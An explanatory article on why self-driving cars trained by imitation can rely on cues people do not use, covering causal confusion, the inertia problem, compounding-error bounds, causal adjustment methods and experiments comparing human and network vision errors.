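# Self-driving cars that generalise unlike people: learned cues, failures in human traffic, and tests before release

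## What it means for a self-driving car to generalise unlike a person

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can drive without human help within stated conditions, such as a mapped part of one city. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called the automated driving system. These cars already carry passengers. The American operator Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

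Much of a self-driving car's behaviour comes from machine learning, in which engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out what to do in each case. No set of examples can include every street, so the network has to generalise, which means applying what it learned from past examples to new cases. If the training recordings include road bikes and commuter bikes, a network that generalises well will also give a cargo bike the room it needs, although a cargo bike looks different and moves at a different speed. People generalise too, but in a different way. A car may therefore handle thousands of ordinary junctions and then fail where a person would have no trouble, or it may drive safely but in a way that other road users do not expect.

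### How the system turns a scene into driving

The classical design divides the work of driving into stages. First, the car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Software then locates the car on a stored map and turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a step engineers call perception. Prediction estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and draws a path for it, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes so that the car follows the path. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) list these stages in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* and argue against dividing the work this way. They worked at Wayve, a London company that builds learned driving systems, so they had a commercial stake in the argument.

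When a cyclist rides towards a parked van, perception detects both and measures the distance between them. Prediction gives a high probability that the cyclist will swing out around the van, planning holds the car back, and control brakes gently. Hawke and colleagues point out that these stages are not fully separate, because the car's own plan changes what other road users do. The cyclist pulls out if the car hangs back, but may wait if it moves closer.

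In a modular system, engineers build and test each stage separately, and each stage passes a fixed description to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that this design gives every module a clear goal and makes failures fairly easy to locate. But they also note that a perception module can score well on a detection measure that has little to do with good planning, and that the planner never receives information the fixed description leaves out. Hawke and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, whom a system may misread if its hand-made list of categories does not include the combination.

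An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into driving as one problem. In the narrowest sense, this means a network that takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. Guan and colleagues use the term more broadly for any system in which training adjusts the learned parts together to improve the final plan, even if the system also produces object lists or maps along the way. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo similarly describes "end-to-end" as a training strategy that a system with separate modules can still use, in an interview reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

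According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its system uses three neural networks and a separate validation layer. The first network quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects. The second is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. It is meant for rare scenes. For example, when a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model's output can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane next to the fire is free. The third network uses the results of the other two to predict the movement of other road users and generate the car's path. The validation layer then checks the path against physical limits and traffic law.

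The driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that turns sensed information into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. People now write less of it by hand. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI infers from a 2024 Waymo paper that the company's software now describes each object by a string of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. People still choose the modules and set the limits that the validation layer enforces, although Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too. Hawke and colleagues favour learning but would leave path-following to classical control methods. Tesla and Wayve present their systems as single networks, but Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI suspects that these systems differ less from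 Waymo's than either side admits.

Waymo writes that its large models let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. A car trained this way can come to rely on cues unfamiliar to people, because engineers don't select the patterns its driving depends on and may not know what they are.

### Training a policy and testing it

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Each recording pairs a situation *s*, what the sensors picked up, with an action *a*, what the human did next. Training adjusts the policy π to reduce the average penalty L(π(*s*), *a*) over all the recordings, where the penalty grows with the distance between the policy's action and the human's. At a zebra crossing, a car trained this way slows where human drivers slowed, but the penalty does not depend on why they slowed.

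In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation, and training makes its actions more or less likely according to the rewards and penalties that follow. A car practising a motorway merge might be rewarded for joining the flow and penalised for forcing another car to brake. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent end-to-end approaches. Guan and colleagues find that imitation is more common, and see the main use of reinforcement learning as helping the policy interact with traffic and recover from its own errors.

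A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a car's training and those it encounters in use. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives the example of a fleet that moves from a city with one kind of bus to one with other kinds. A driving policy can also cause a shift through its own errors. A small steering error puts the car closer to the kerb than the human drivers in the training recordings ever went. The next error is larger because the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from that position.

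A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) describes one in policies that receive a series of target points along their route, where a car that has drifted off course steers towards the nearest point. This brings the car back to the middle of its lane if the point is close, but the car may cut the turn if the point lies far ahead, around a corner. Shortcuts can also arise from causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for the cause of that action.

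Whether testers notice such a fault depends on the kind of test. An open-loop test compares a model's plan with recorded driving, and the plan never affects what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the scene it must handle next. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that cuts across three lanes of a freeway. In a replay, the surrounding traffic moves as it did on the day, even if the tested car brakes or swerves, whereas in a closed-loop simulation the other cars react. The difference matters even on an empty road. Suppose a model plans, at every moment, to be twenty centimetres too far left one second later. An open-loop test records an error of twenty centimetres each time, because the replay keeps putting the car back on the human's path. In a closed loop the errors add up, and within ten seconds the car could be two metres off course and in the next lane. Guan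 and colleagues therefore treat open-loop distance scores as limited evidence of safe driving.

### Cue, error and behaviour

Saying that a car does not generalise like a person can mean three different things. It can mean that the model relies on a pattern in its input that a competent human driver would not use for that decision (a claim about cues), that the car and human drivers fail on different cases (a claim about errors), or that the car's behaviour surprises the people around it (a claim about behaviour). An invented case shows that these claims differ, though writers often treat them as the same. In it, a woman pushes a bicycle across a road at night, well away from any crossing.

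A self-driving car can rely on a cue that people don't use and still behave, and make mistakes, as human drivers do. For example, its model might detect a woman crossing the road mainly by a faint shimmer that the car's camera produces around her thin wheel spokes under street lamps. Human drivers don't see the shimmer, but the car still slows when an attentive driver would. Where the lamps don't reach, the shimmer disappears and human drivers also fail to notice her, so the car misses the same crossings that they miss.

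A self-driving car's model can rely on the shape and movement of a walking body, as a human driver does, yet fail in different cases. The model misses a pedestrian when there is a raindrop on the lens, while human drivers miss her when they glance at the dashboard. To an observer, both failures look like late braking. Error consistency is the overlap between two observers' errors beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If a car and a person each miss 10 of the same 100 crossings and their misses are unrelated, they should share about one. Sharing eight would suggest a common difficulty, although their accuracy is 90 per cent in either case.

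A car can also surprise people even when it detects them much as a person would. Suppose that it detects the woman by the usual cues and misses her only when people would. When it does detect her, it stops thirty metres short and stays there until she has left the far pavement. A human driver would have slowed and passed behind her. She hesitates in the road, unsure what the car is waiting for, and the driver behind, who expected it to keep moving, has to brake hard.

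The three can form a chain, in which an odd cue fails in a case that no person would get wrong, and the car then does something that nobody expects. But each link needs its own evidence. In 2023, Cummings described phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and may be hit from behind. Many drivers had reported it, but she wrote that its cause was still unknown.

### Must the concepts match, or only the results?

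In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) offer a general account of why people and machines handle new cases differently. They separate three meanings of generalisation: the process of forming a concept or rule from examples, the resulting concept or rule, and its application to new data. They argue that people form sparse concepts that they can combine and apply to new situations by analogy. People need few examples because they already have common-sense knowledge, much of it causal, of how objects move and how others behave. A driver who has never met a loose horse on a motorway still knows that it is heavy and may bolt.

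Neural networks are a form of statistical learning, which uses correlations to find patterns and probability distributions. It can handle far more data than a person can, and more complex data. Its mathematical theory mostly assumes that new data resemble the training data, and no guarantee holds in general when they do not. Ilievski and colleagues name two ways for a model to fail. In undergeneralisation, a change that should not matter, such as a slight disturbance of the camera, alters the model's output considerably. In overgeneralisation, the model gives a confident wrong answer because it ignores a difference that does matter. They also consider the assumption that large pre-trained models generalise to entirely new tasks still unsubstantiated. This is relevant to the plan to use vision-language models for rare road scenes, though their paper synthesises work across AI and cognitive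 science and contains no driving experiment.

Ilievski and colleagues hold that in teams of people and machines, a model's output need only match human concepts, and the process behind it may differ. But when the person and the machine disagree, as when a program predicts one type of tumour and the doctor diagnoses another, they say that resolving the disagreement requires shared concepts in the process as well.

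The condition matters more on a road than in a clinic. A doctor can stop and examine what the program based its answer on, but a pedestrian and an approaching car have perhaps two seconds. Any repair has to happen before they meet, in design and testing, or afterwards. Testers can confirm matching results only in the cases they try. If a car brakes for the woman because it detects the shimmer around her spokes, a hundred correct stops for bicycles give little reason to expect it to stop for someone pushing a pram with solid wheels.

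Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can sensibly ask whether they share values, and that using the same word does not prove that they share a concept. One of their examples is an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. They take a deeper version of the point from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. Everything the linguist can observe fits "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well.

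The word "pedestrian" raises the same doubt. To a driver it means a person on foot, who has somewhere to go and may step out anywhere. A trained network relies on whatever pattern best separated the labelled images, and if most of the pedestrians in them were on pavements and crossings, that pattern may include the pavement or the crossing. The driver and the network could agree on every training image and still disagree about the woman with the bicycle. Rane and colleagues cite the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as a real case, but their source is a news report, and their argument is conceptual rather than experimental. A system built on the hand-made categories that Hawke and colleagues criticised could also misclassify the same woman, so the mismatch is not limited to learned categories.

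The two papers are closer than they look. Rane and colleagues' concrete goal is communication with machines that is "functionally equivalent" to communication among people, and that goal is judged by results. The papers disagree about how much we can assume about the next case from a good result alone.

### Where being unlike a person helps

Human likeness is not a goal in itself. Rane and colleagues recall that the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with a move that he said no human would have made. A car's sensors can cover every side at once, and its software does not get tired or distracted by a phone. According to Waymo, lidar captures the geometry of a scene with millimetre precision, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog and dust that hide things from a camera. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the company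 considers both sensors important to safety "under all conditions". Waymo also claims more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers.

These statements come from a company with a commercial interest in them. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the standards Waymo recommends to regulators favour its own head start, and that Tesla is relying on cameras alone. But the sensors' physical advantage does not depend on marketing. If lidar detects the woman beyond the headlights, whom a driver cannot see, the system has a chance to brake for her.

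A cue is dependable if it stays connected with the danger when conditions change. A laser pulse comes back from the woman's body because the body is there, whatever the street and whether or not she has a bicycle. The shimmer around the spokes has no such connection with a person in the road. But a reliable measurement protects nobody if the rest of the system overrides it. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings relays Cruise's explanation that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected the lidar data that showed the correct position.

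## Why training on human driving can select cues no human uses

Imitation learning penalises a network for departing from what the human driver did, regardless of why the driver did it, so a cue can help lower the penalty without being the driver's reason for acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, because the light was on in almost every recorded frame in which the driver was braking. But the braking caused the light to come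 on, so when the network drives, nothing switches the light on in the first place, and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

### An effect mistaken for a cause

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph of two successive moments, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows run from the earlier scene and the driver's earlier action to everything the camera records a moment later. The pedestrian is in the new image because she was already in the road, and the light is on because the driver was already braking. Further arrows run to the driver's next action, but only from the parts of the new scene the driver responds to, which include the pedestrian but not the light. The light is still correlated with the next action because both depend on what happened a moment before. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

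Testing the network on recordings kept out of training does not reveal the fault. The same driver produced those recordings, so the light predicts braking in them too. The light stops being a reliable cue only when the network takes over, because it then shows the network's own earlier action instead of the driver's.

An experimenter could find out whether the light causes the braking by switching it on and off by hand. The driver's braking would not change. Switching the light on this way is an intervention, written do(light = on) in causal theory to distinguish it from observing that the light is on. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the driver's response to interventions requires the correct causal graph. Recordings alone do not, in general, determine that graph.

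The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues built simpler versions of it. They took standard control tasks and video games and added the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks that received the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out games better than networks without it, but scored worse when they played. Across the tasks, the networks with the extra input either caught up only after many more demonstrations or never caught up.

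Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained two networks with the same architecture on overhead images, but only one also received the car's past path as an input.

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
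| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network given the past path had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted human driving better, but it drove about half as far and collided about twice as often as the network without it. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, would not explain this, because the better predictions were for recordings outside the training set. However, the collision counts vary so widely that their ranges overlap. De Haan and colleagues interpret the result as causal confusion, but Wang and colleagues did not.

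### Copying the past

Few developers would give a driving network a view of the brake light, but many give it the car's own speed, which also indicates what the last action was. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a recorder stores 10 frames a second. The driver brakes for 299 frames and moves off in the last. The rule "repeat the last action" is right in 299 of the 300 frames, but a car that follows it never moves off, because its last action was always to brake.

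The rule that the driver follows can score lower than copying. If the driver takes half a second to react to the green light, "go when the light is green" is wrong in five of the 300 frames. Unless the network also learns the reaction time, copying has a lower average error. Copying is also easier to learn because it needs only one number, while the driver's rule depends on a distant traffic light that fills a few pixels of a large image.

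Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this failure in simulated city traffic and named it the inertia problem. It is a form of the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats past actions instead of responding to the scene. Their network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped, so low speed came to predict no acceleration. The trained car stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. The demonstrations came from a computer-controlled expert that had full information about the scene and obeyed the traffic rules, so good demonstrations do not prevent the problem.

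Codevilla and colleagues note that if the speed is left out, the network cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the desired speed. But each added input makes the training examples sparser. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that inertia is worst in models that receive the car's own state, which more easily end up in combinations of speed, past commands and scenery that the training data hardly cover.

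*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) measured how often cars became stuck on 100 trips in one town of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A trip counted as an inertia failure if the car stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before its time ran out. Two earlier imitation-based planners failed this way on 40 and 42 per cent of trips, and hit another car on 25 and 35 per cent. A car that followed its planned path at constant speed never became stuck but collided on 71 per cent of trips, so a remedy for inertia can increase collisions.

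Their own system became stuck on 6 per cent of trips and collided on 14 per cent. It compresses the positions of other vehicles into 128 numbers and selects those whose past values help to forecast the car's speed. Two numbers passed this causal test, and both mainly reflected the traffic directly ahead. Most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the design, because a version that used all 128 numbers did almost as well, with 4 per cent stuck and 18 per cent in collisions. The selection helped more when both versions had only 100 examples from a new town to learn from. The full system then failed on 29 per cent of trips, compared with 38 per cent for the version without selection.

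### Hiding the past during training

The most direct remedy is to hide the car's past motion from the network in some training examples. If it is missing from half of them, the network has to learn to predict the driver's action from something else in the scene. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 planner trained by imitation, removed past motion at random in this way.

De Haan and colleagues tested a version of the method, called dropout, on their altered tasks. It helped in two simple control problems but fell well short of their own method, which tries different sets of inputs. It improved performance in only one of three video games. The network can still rely on the misleading input whenever dropout does not remove it.

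Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *CausalVAD* that random removal also discards useful information. A car approaching a queue needs to know its own speed to judge how hard to brake, but that speed becomes a misleading cue once the car has stopped.

Codevilla and colleagues instead kept speed as an input and also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. To do this, the part that processes images has to detect curves, free space and traffic lights, which help predict speed. The controller can then use those features and depend less on the speed input. This weakens the shortcut but does not remove it, because standing still and staying still remain correlated in the data.

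### Why small errors compound

Even a policy without an obvious shortcut makes occasional errors, which can build up like those of the car that drifts towards the kerb. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a situation the expert would encounter. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If *J*(π) is the policy's expected total cost and *J*(π\*) the expert's, then

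*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε.

*T* is squared because an error can happen at any of the *T* steps and can affect up to *T* steps. The probability of an error at each step is ε. After the first error, the car may be in a situation that the expert never entered, and in the worst case it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. Multiplying *T* chances of an error by ε and by *T* steps of loss gives *T*²ε.

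A one-minute drive with 10 decisions a second has *T* = 600. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the car would make 0.6 errors on average if errors had no effect on later decisions. The bound allows an extra cost of 360. A worst-case bound can be higher than the actual cost, but Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which errors do grow this way. In that example, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, so an error persists until another happens to cancel it. With the same numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 5 errors in the first ten seconds and about 126 in the full minute, which is more than 25 times as many errors in six times the time.

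Errors usually grow less than the quadratic bound allows when a car is keeping its lane. If the car drifts slightly and the network still steers back towards the centre, the error disappears. The bound describes what can happen when the recordings don't show how to recover.

Ross and colleagues propose to supply that guidance with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy first learns from the expert's recordings. It then drives, and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action. Engineers add these examples to the original data, train a new policy on all of it and repeat.

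In the traffic-light example, having the expert label frames from the policy's own driving directly counters the rule of copying the car's last action. Suppose the policy stays put for 20 seconds after the light turns green. The expert labels all 200 frames "accelerate", although the car's last action in each was to brake. Copying was wrong in one of the original 300 frames, and with these 200 added, it is wrong in 201 of 500.

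The matching bound grows with *T* instead of *T*²:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always limit the damage to 5 units, the extra cost in the one-minute drive is at most 3. But the two bounds use different error rates, and the rate in the policy's own situations may be higher. The improvement also depends on whether the expert can recover from the error. If the wrong action sends the car off a bridge, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

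Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms no one. On a road, an imperfect policy has to be allowed to reach dangerous situations before an expert can label them. De Haan and colleagues note this difficulty and offer an alternative that needs fewer corrections. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then test which subset leads to the best driving or agrees best with the expert. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates the value of each input separately.

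In the two control problems, the method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels in one problem and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar scores. In the video games, however, asking the expert did not work, and only trial runs solved the problem. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the method only in synthetic settings. For a car, the trial runs would have to be simulated.

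### Inferring goals from a driver who noticed something else

A car could infer what human drivers want and work out how to achieve it, instead of copying their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers these goals by looking for the rewards that would make a person's behaviour sensible. Goals carry over to unfamiliar streets more easily than actions do. But people act on what they have noticed and understood, which may differ from what the car has recorded. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows formally how this difference leads to wrong conclusions about what people want.

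Suppose that the observer sees a path ζ and wants to find the rewards *R* behind it. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*R* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*) *P*(*R*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate *P*(ζ | *R*), the observer estimates how likely someone with goals *R* would be to take that path. Standard methods assume that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world, *D*, which describes what follows from each action. Rane and colleagues replace it with the simplified picture *D*′ that the person actually uses, and infer both unknowns together:

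*P*(*R*, *D*′ | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *D*′) *P*(*R*, *D*′).

Their example is a pedestrian who waits in a bike lane without realising that it is one, so she doesn't expect bicycles there. An observer who assumes that she knows about the lane has to explain why she stays in it, and may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

The harm from ignoring *D*′ has an upper limit. When the two methods each produce a policy for the real task, the difference in value between the policies is at most

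[γ / (1 − γ)²] × *R*max × *d*.

*R*max is the size of the largest reward, and *d* is the greatest mismatch between *D* and *D*′ for any single action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The first term is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so the same misunderstanding can do far more harm when the planner looks further ahead. The difference can be as large as this bound, but the bound does not show how large a typical error is.

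Rane and colleagues then compared their method with people. They built small mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Some blocks had light blue notches that a traveller could walk through, but some simulated travellers did not notice them. In the hardest case, a traveller who overlooked the notches preferred the pink goal but could reach it without using a notch in only one of three mazes, so it went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method inferred with confidence that the traveller preferred yellow. The method that allowed for the overlooked notches correctly inferred a preference for pink.

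One hundred participants watched the same paths and judged both what each traveller preferred and whether the traveller knew about the notches. In the hardest case, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 per cent did. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the method that modelled the traveller's concepts and at 0.757 with the standard one, but each correlation is based on only four data points. The instructions told participants that travellers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can take this possibility into account once they know about it. The programmers had likewise built this possibility into the method that modelled concepts. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there are countless things a person might fail to notice on a real street.

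The same mismatch can enter driving data. For example, the roof-mounted lidar on a human-driven recording car might detect a child behind a low wall, where the driver cannot see her, and the driver might pass at full speed. A system trained on the assumption that the driver knew about the child could learn that this is an acceptable speed at which to pass a child. Rane and colleagues give a similar case, in which a driver moves towards a car in the blind spot and a braking system should not treat this as a sign that the driver wants to ram it.

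The driver may also have noticed something the recorder missed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies such hidden confounders, which influence the recorded decisions but do not appear in the data. If a driver pulls over because of a siren and the car records no sound, a network can only connect the manoeuvre with something in the image, such as a side street that happened to be there. Shao's imitation experiments demonstrate the mechanism in ticket pricing and simulated robots, not in driving.

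Some deviations from the middle of the lane reflect only a driver's personal style or imprecise steering, and a network may link them to irrelevant parts of the scene. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, argue that causal confusion comes from this noise in the human paths as well as from misleading inputs. They therefore replace points on the human path with nearby points on the lane's centre line, and penalise plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. They report that this beat pure imitation with the same network in closed-loop simulation. But if a driver moves slightly left to give a cyclist room, the correction may move the example back to the centre line and remove behaviour the car should learn.

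### Adjusting for the surroundings

Causal statistics can remove the influence of a confounder without experimenting on the driver. In a hypothetical set of recordings, half the streets are busy. Parked bicycles line 80 per cent of the busy streets and 20 per cent of the quiet ones. Drivers slow down on 70 per cent of trips through busy streets and 10 per cent of trips through quiet ones, whether or not bicycles are parked there. A network trained only on the bicycles would still learn a strong association, because drivers slow on 58 per cent of trips past parked bicycles and 22 per cent of trips without them.

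Backdoor adjustment calculates the effect of the bicycles separately for busy and quiet streets, then averages the results according to how common each kind of street is overall:

*P*(*Y* | do(*S* = *s*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *S* = *s*, *Z* = *z*) *P*(*Z* = *z*).

*S* is the cue, *Y* is the driver's action, *Z* is the confounder, and the sum is over all values *z* of *Z*. The result is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 per cent with bicycles and also 40 per cent without them, so the apparent effect disappears.

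The calculation requires a record of which streets were busy, but in a driving network nobody has labelled all the circumstances that might act as confounders. Tang and colleagues try to solve this problem in CausalVAD, which modifies an end-to-end system called VAD. One of their concerns is that a car may learn to slow at every junction because other vehicles often brake there. It may then slow at empty junctions and react late when a vehicle brakes elsewhere.

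Tang and colleagues first run a trained copy of VAD over the whole training set and group its internal descriptions of objects, road layout and traffic into 19 typical patterns, which stand in for the unknown confounders. A new network then learns to estimate how much of each description the patterns can predict, and subtracts part of that amount before planning. In the supplement, they call this a tractable approximation to backdoor adjustment and say it does not prove that the network has identified true causes. The method assumes that the misleading part of a description is added to the useful part. And because the patterns come from a network that may already rely on misleading cues, subtracting them could also remove useful information.

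On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, the average distance between the planned and human paths fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres compared with the small version of VAD, and the collision rate fell from 0.44 to 0.11 per cent. These are open-loop results, and the shortcuts can improve open-loop scores. Success in closed-loop simulation, a more relevant measure, rose from 14.18 to 19.42 per cent, so the car still failed most of its tasks.

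Tang and colleagues also set the car's speed input to zero. The original system's error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, and CausalVAD's rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. CausalVAD stayed more accurate, but the error grew about ninefold in both systems, so the adjustment hardly changed their relative sensitivity to the speed input. A planner needs to know how fast the car is moving, so some sensitivity is appropriate. However, the supplement describes the original system as having no ego-status inputs, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect.

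### Whether very large fleets solve the problem

More recordings do not necessarily remove a misleading cue. If a fleet records a thousand times as many red lights, "repeat the last action" is still right in 299 of every 300 frames. The extra data give a more precise estimate of the correlation but do not show whether it is causal. Codevilla and colleagues found that adding demonstrations brought diminishing returns and sometimes worsened performance in unfamiliar settings. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so additional hours can add repetition faster than variety. However, their largest training set contained 100 hours from one simulated town.

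A large fleet also records more of the rare moments that separate a cue from its cause, such as a car moving off while everything around it is still. Engineers can give those moments more weight in training. In the altered games and control tasks that de Haan and colleagues tested, more demonstrations closed the gap in some cases but not in others. Commercial developers may also combine imitation with reinforcement learning and separate safety checks, and the bounds for plain imitation do not cover such combinations.

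According to the theory, a network is likely to learn a cue that humans don't use when the cue predicts the driver's actions in the recordings and is easy for the network to use. The cue becomes dangerous if it no longer predicts what a human driver would do once the policy is driving. None of these studies measures how often that happens in a system trained on millions of miles from a commercial fleet.

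## Experiments that compare human and machine vision

Vision researchers compare people with neural networks by showing both the same pictures and recording which ones each gets wrong. If a network relies on a cue that people don't use, it should fail on some pictures that people find easy and succeed on some that they find hard. In most of these experiments, observers name an object, which is only a small part of driving, but a car's perception stage has to do it too. In a laboratory, the experimenter also knows the right answer and can present the same case to every observer.

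### Comparing errors image by image

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) ran a typical experiment in *LAION-C*. Nineteen students sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest and looked at distorted photographs for 2.5 seconds each. After each photograph, they had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons for categories such as dogs, boats, and cars and trucks. Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers and gave 58 networks the same task. Experiments like this need distorted photographs because people and good networks make too few mistakes on clear ones for a useful comparison.

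Researchers express error consistency, the overlap in errors beyond chance, as a number called κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on a photograph if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 10 of 100 photographs wrong, and 5 of these errors fall on the same photographs. The person alone is wrong on 5 and the network alone on another 5, so they agree on the other 90. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so the expected agreement is 82 per cent. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 1 means that the two observers fail on the same photographs, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance would produce.

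Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They prove that if two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the same overlap. A κ of 0.44 means the overlap is as if the network had copied the person's success or failure on 44 of the 100 photographs.

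### From texture bias to the models of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 and 2019, researchers made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks tended to name the object that the texture came from, while people named the shape. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that some later models lost this texture bias. People decide by shape 96 per cent of the time and the image generator Imagen does so 99 per cent of the time, yet Imagen's κ with people is only 0.31.

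Older tests made pictures unfamiliar by adding blur or noise. The huge collections of web pictures now used to train networks already include both, so a good score on those tests no longer shows that a network trained this way can handle something new. Li and colleagues invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the model that was most accurate overall and for the human participants. Guessing would give about 6 per cent.

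| Distortion | Most accurate model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Overlaid shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The best person differs from row to row because each participant saw only two of the distortions. Overall, the model beat the best participants by 12 percentage points, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead of networks. But the model's lead comes from the three distortions that cover the object or change its lighting. On the three that break up the object's outline and surface, the best participants were still more accurate. The vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1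 and 50.2 per cent, above the average person, but newer models have replaced both.

The stickers show how a network can reach the right answer in a different way from people. At the strongest setting, they hide about 92 per cent of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that networks succeed by using the parts of the background that remain visible, though they did not test which cues the networks used. A network could similarly recognise a mostly hidden car by the road around it, which would work well until the car was somewhere cars don't usually stand.

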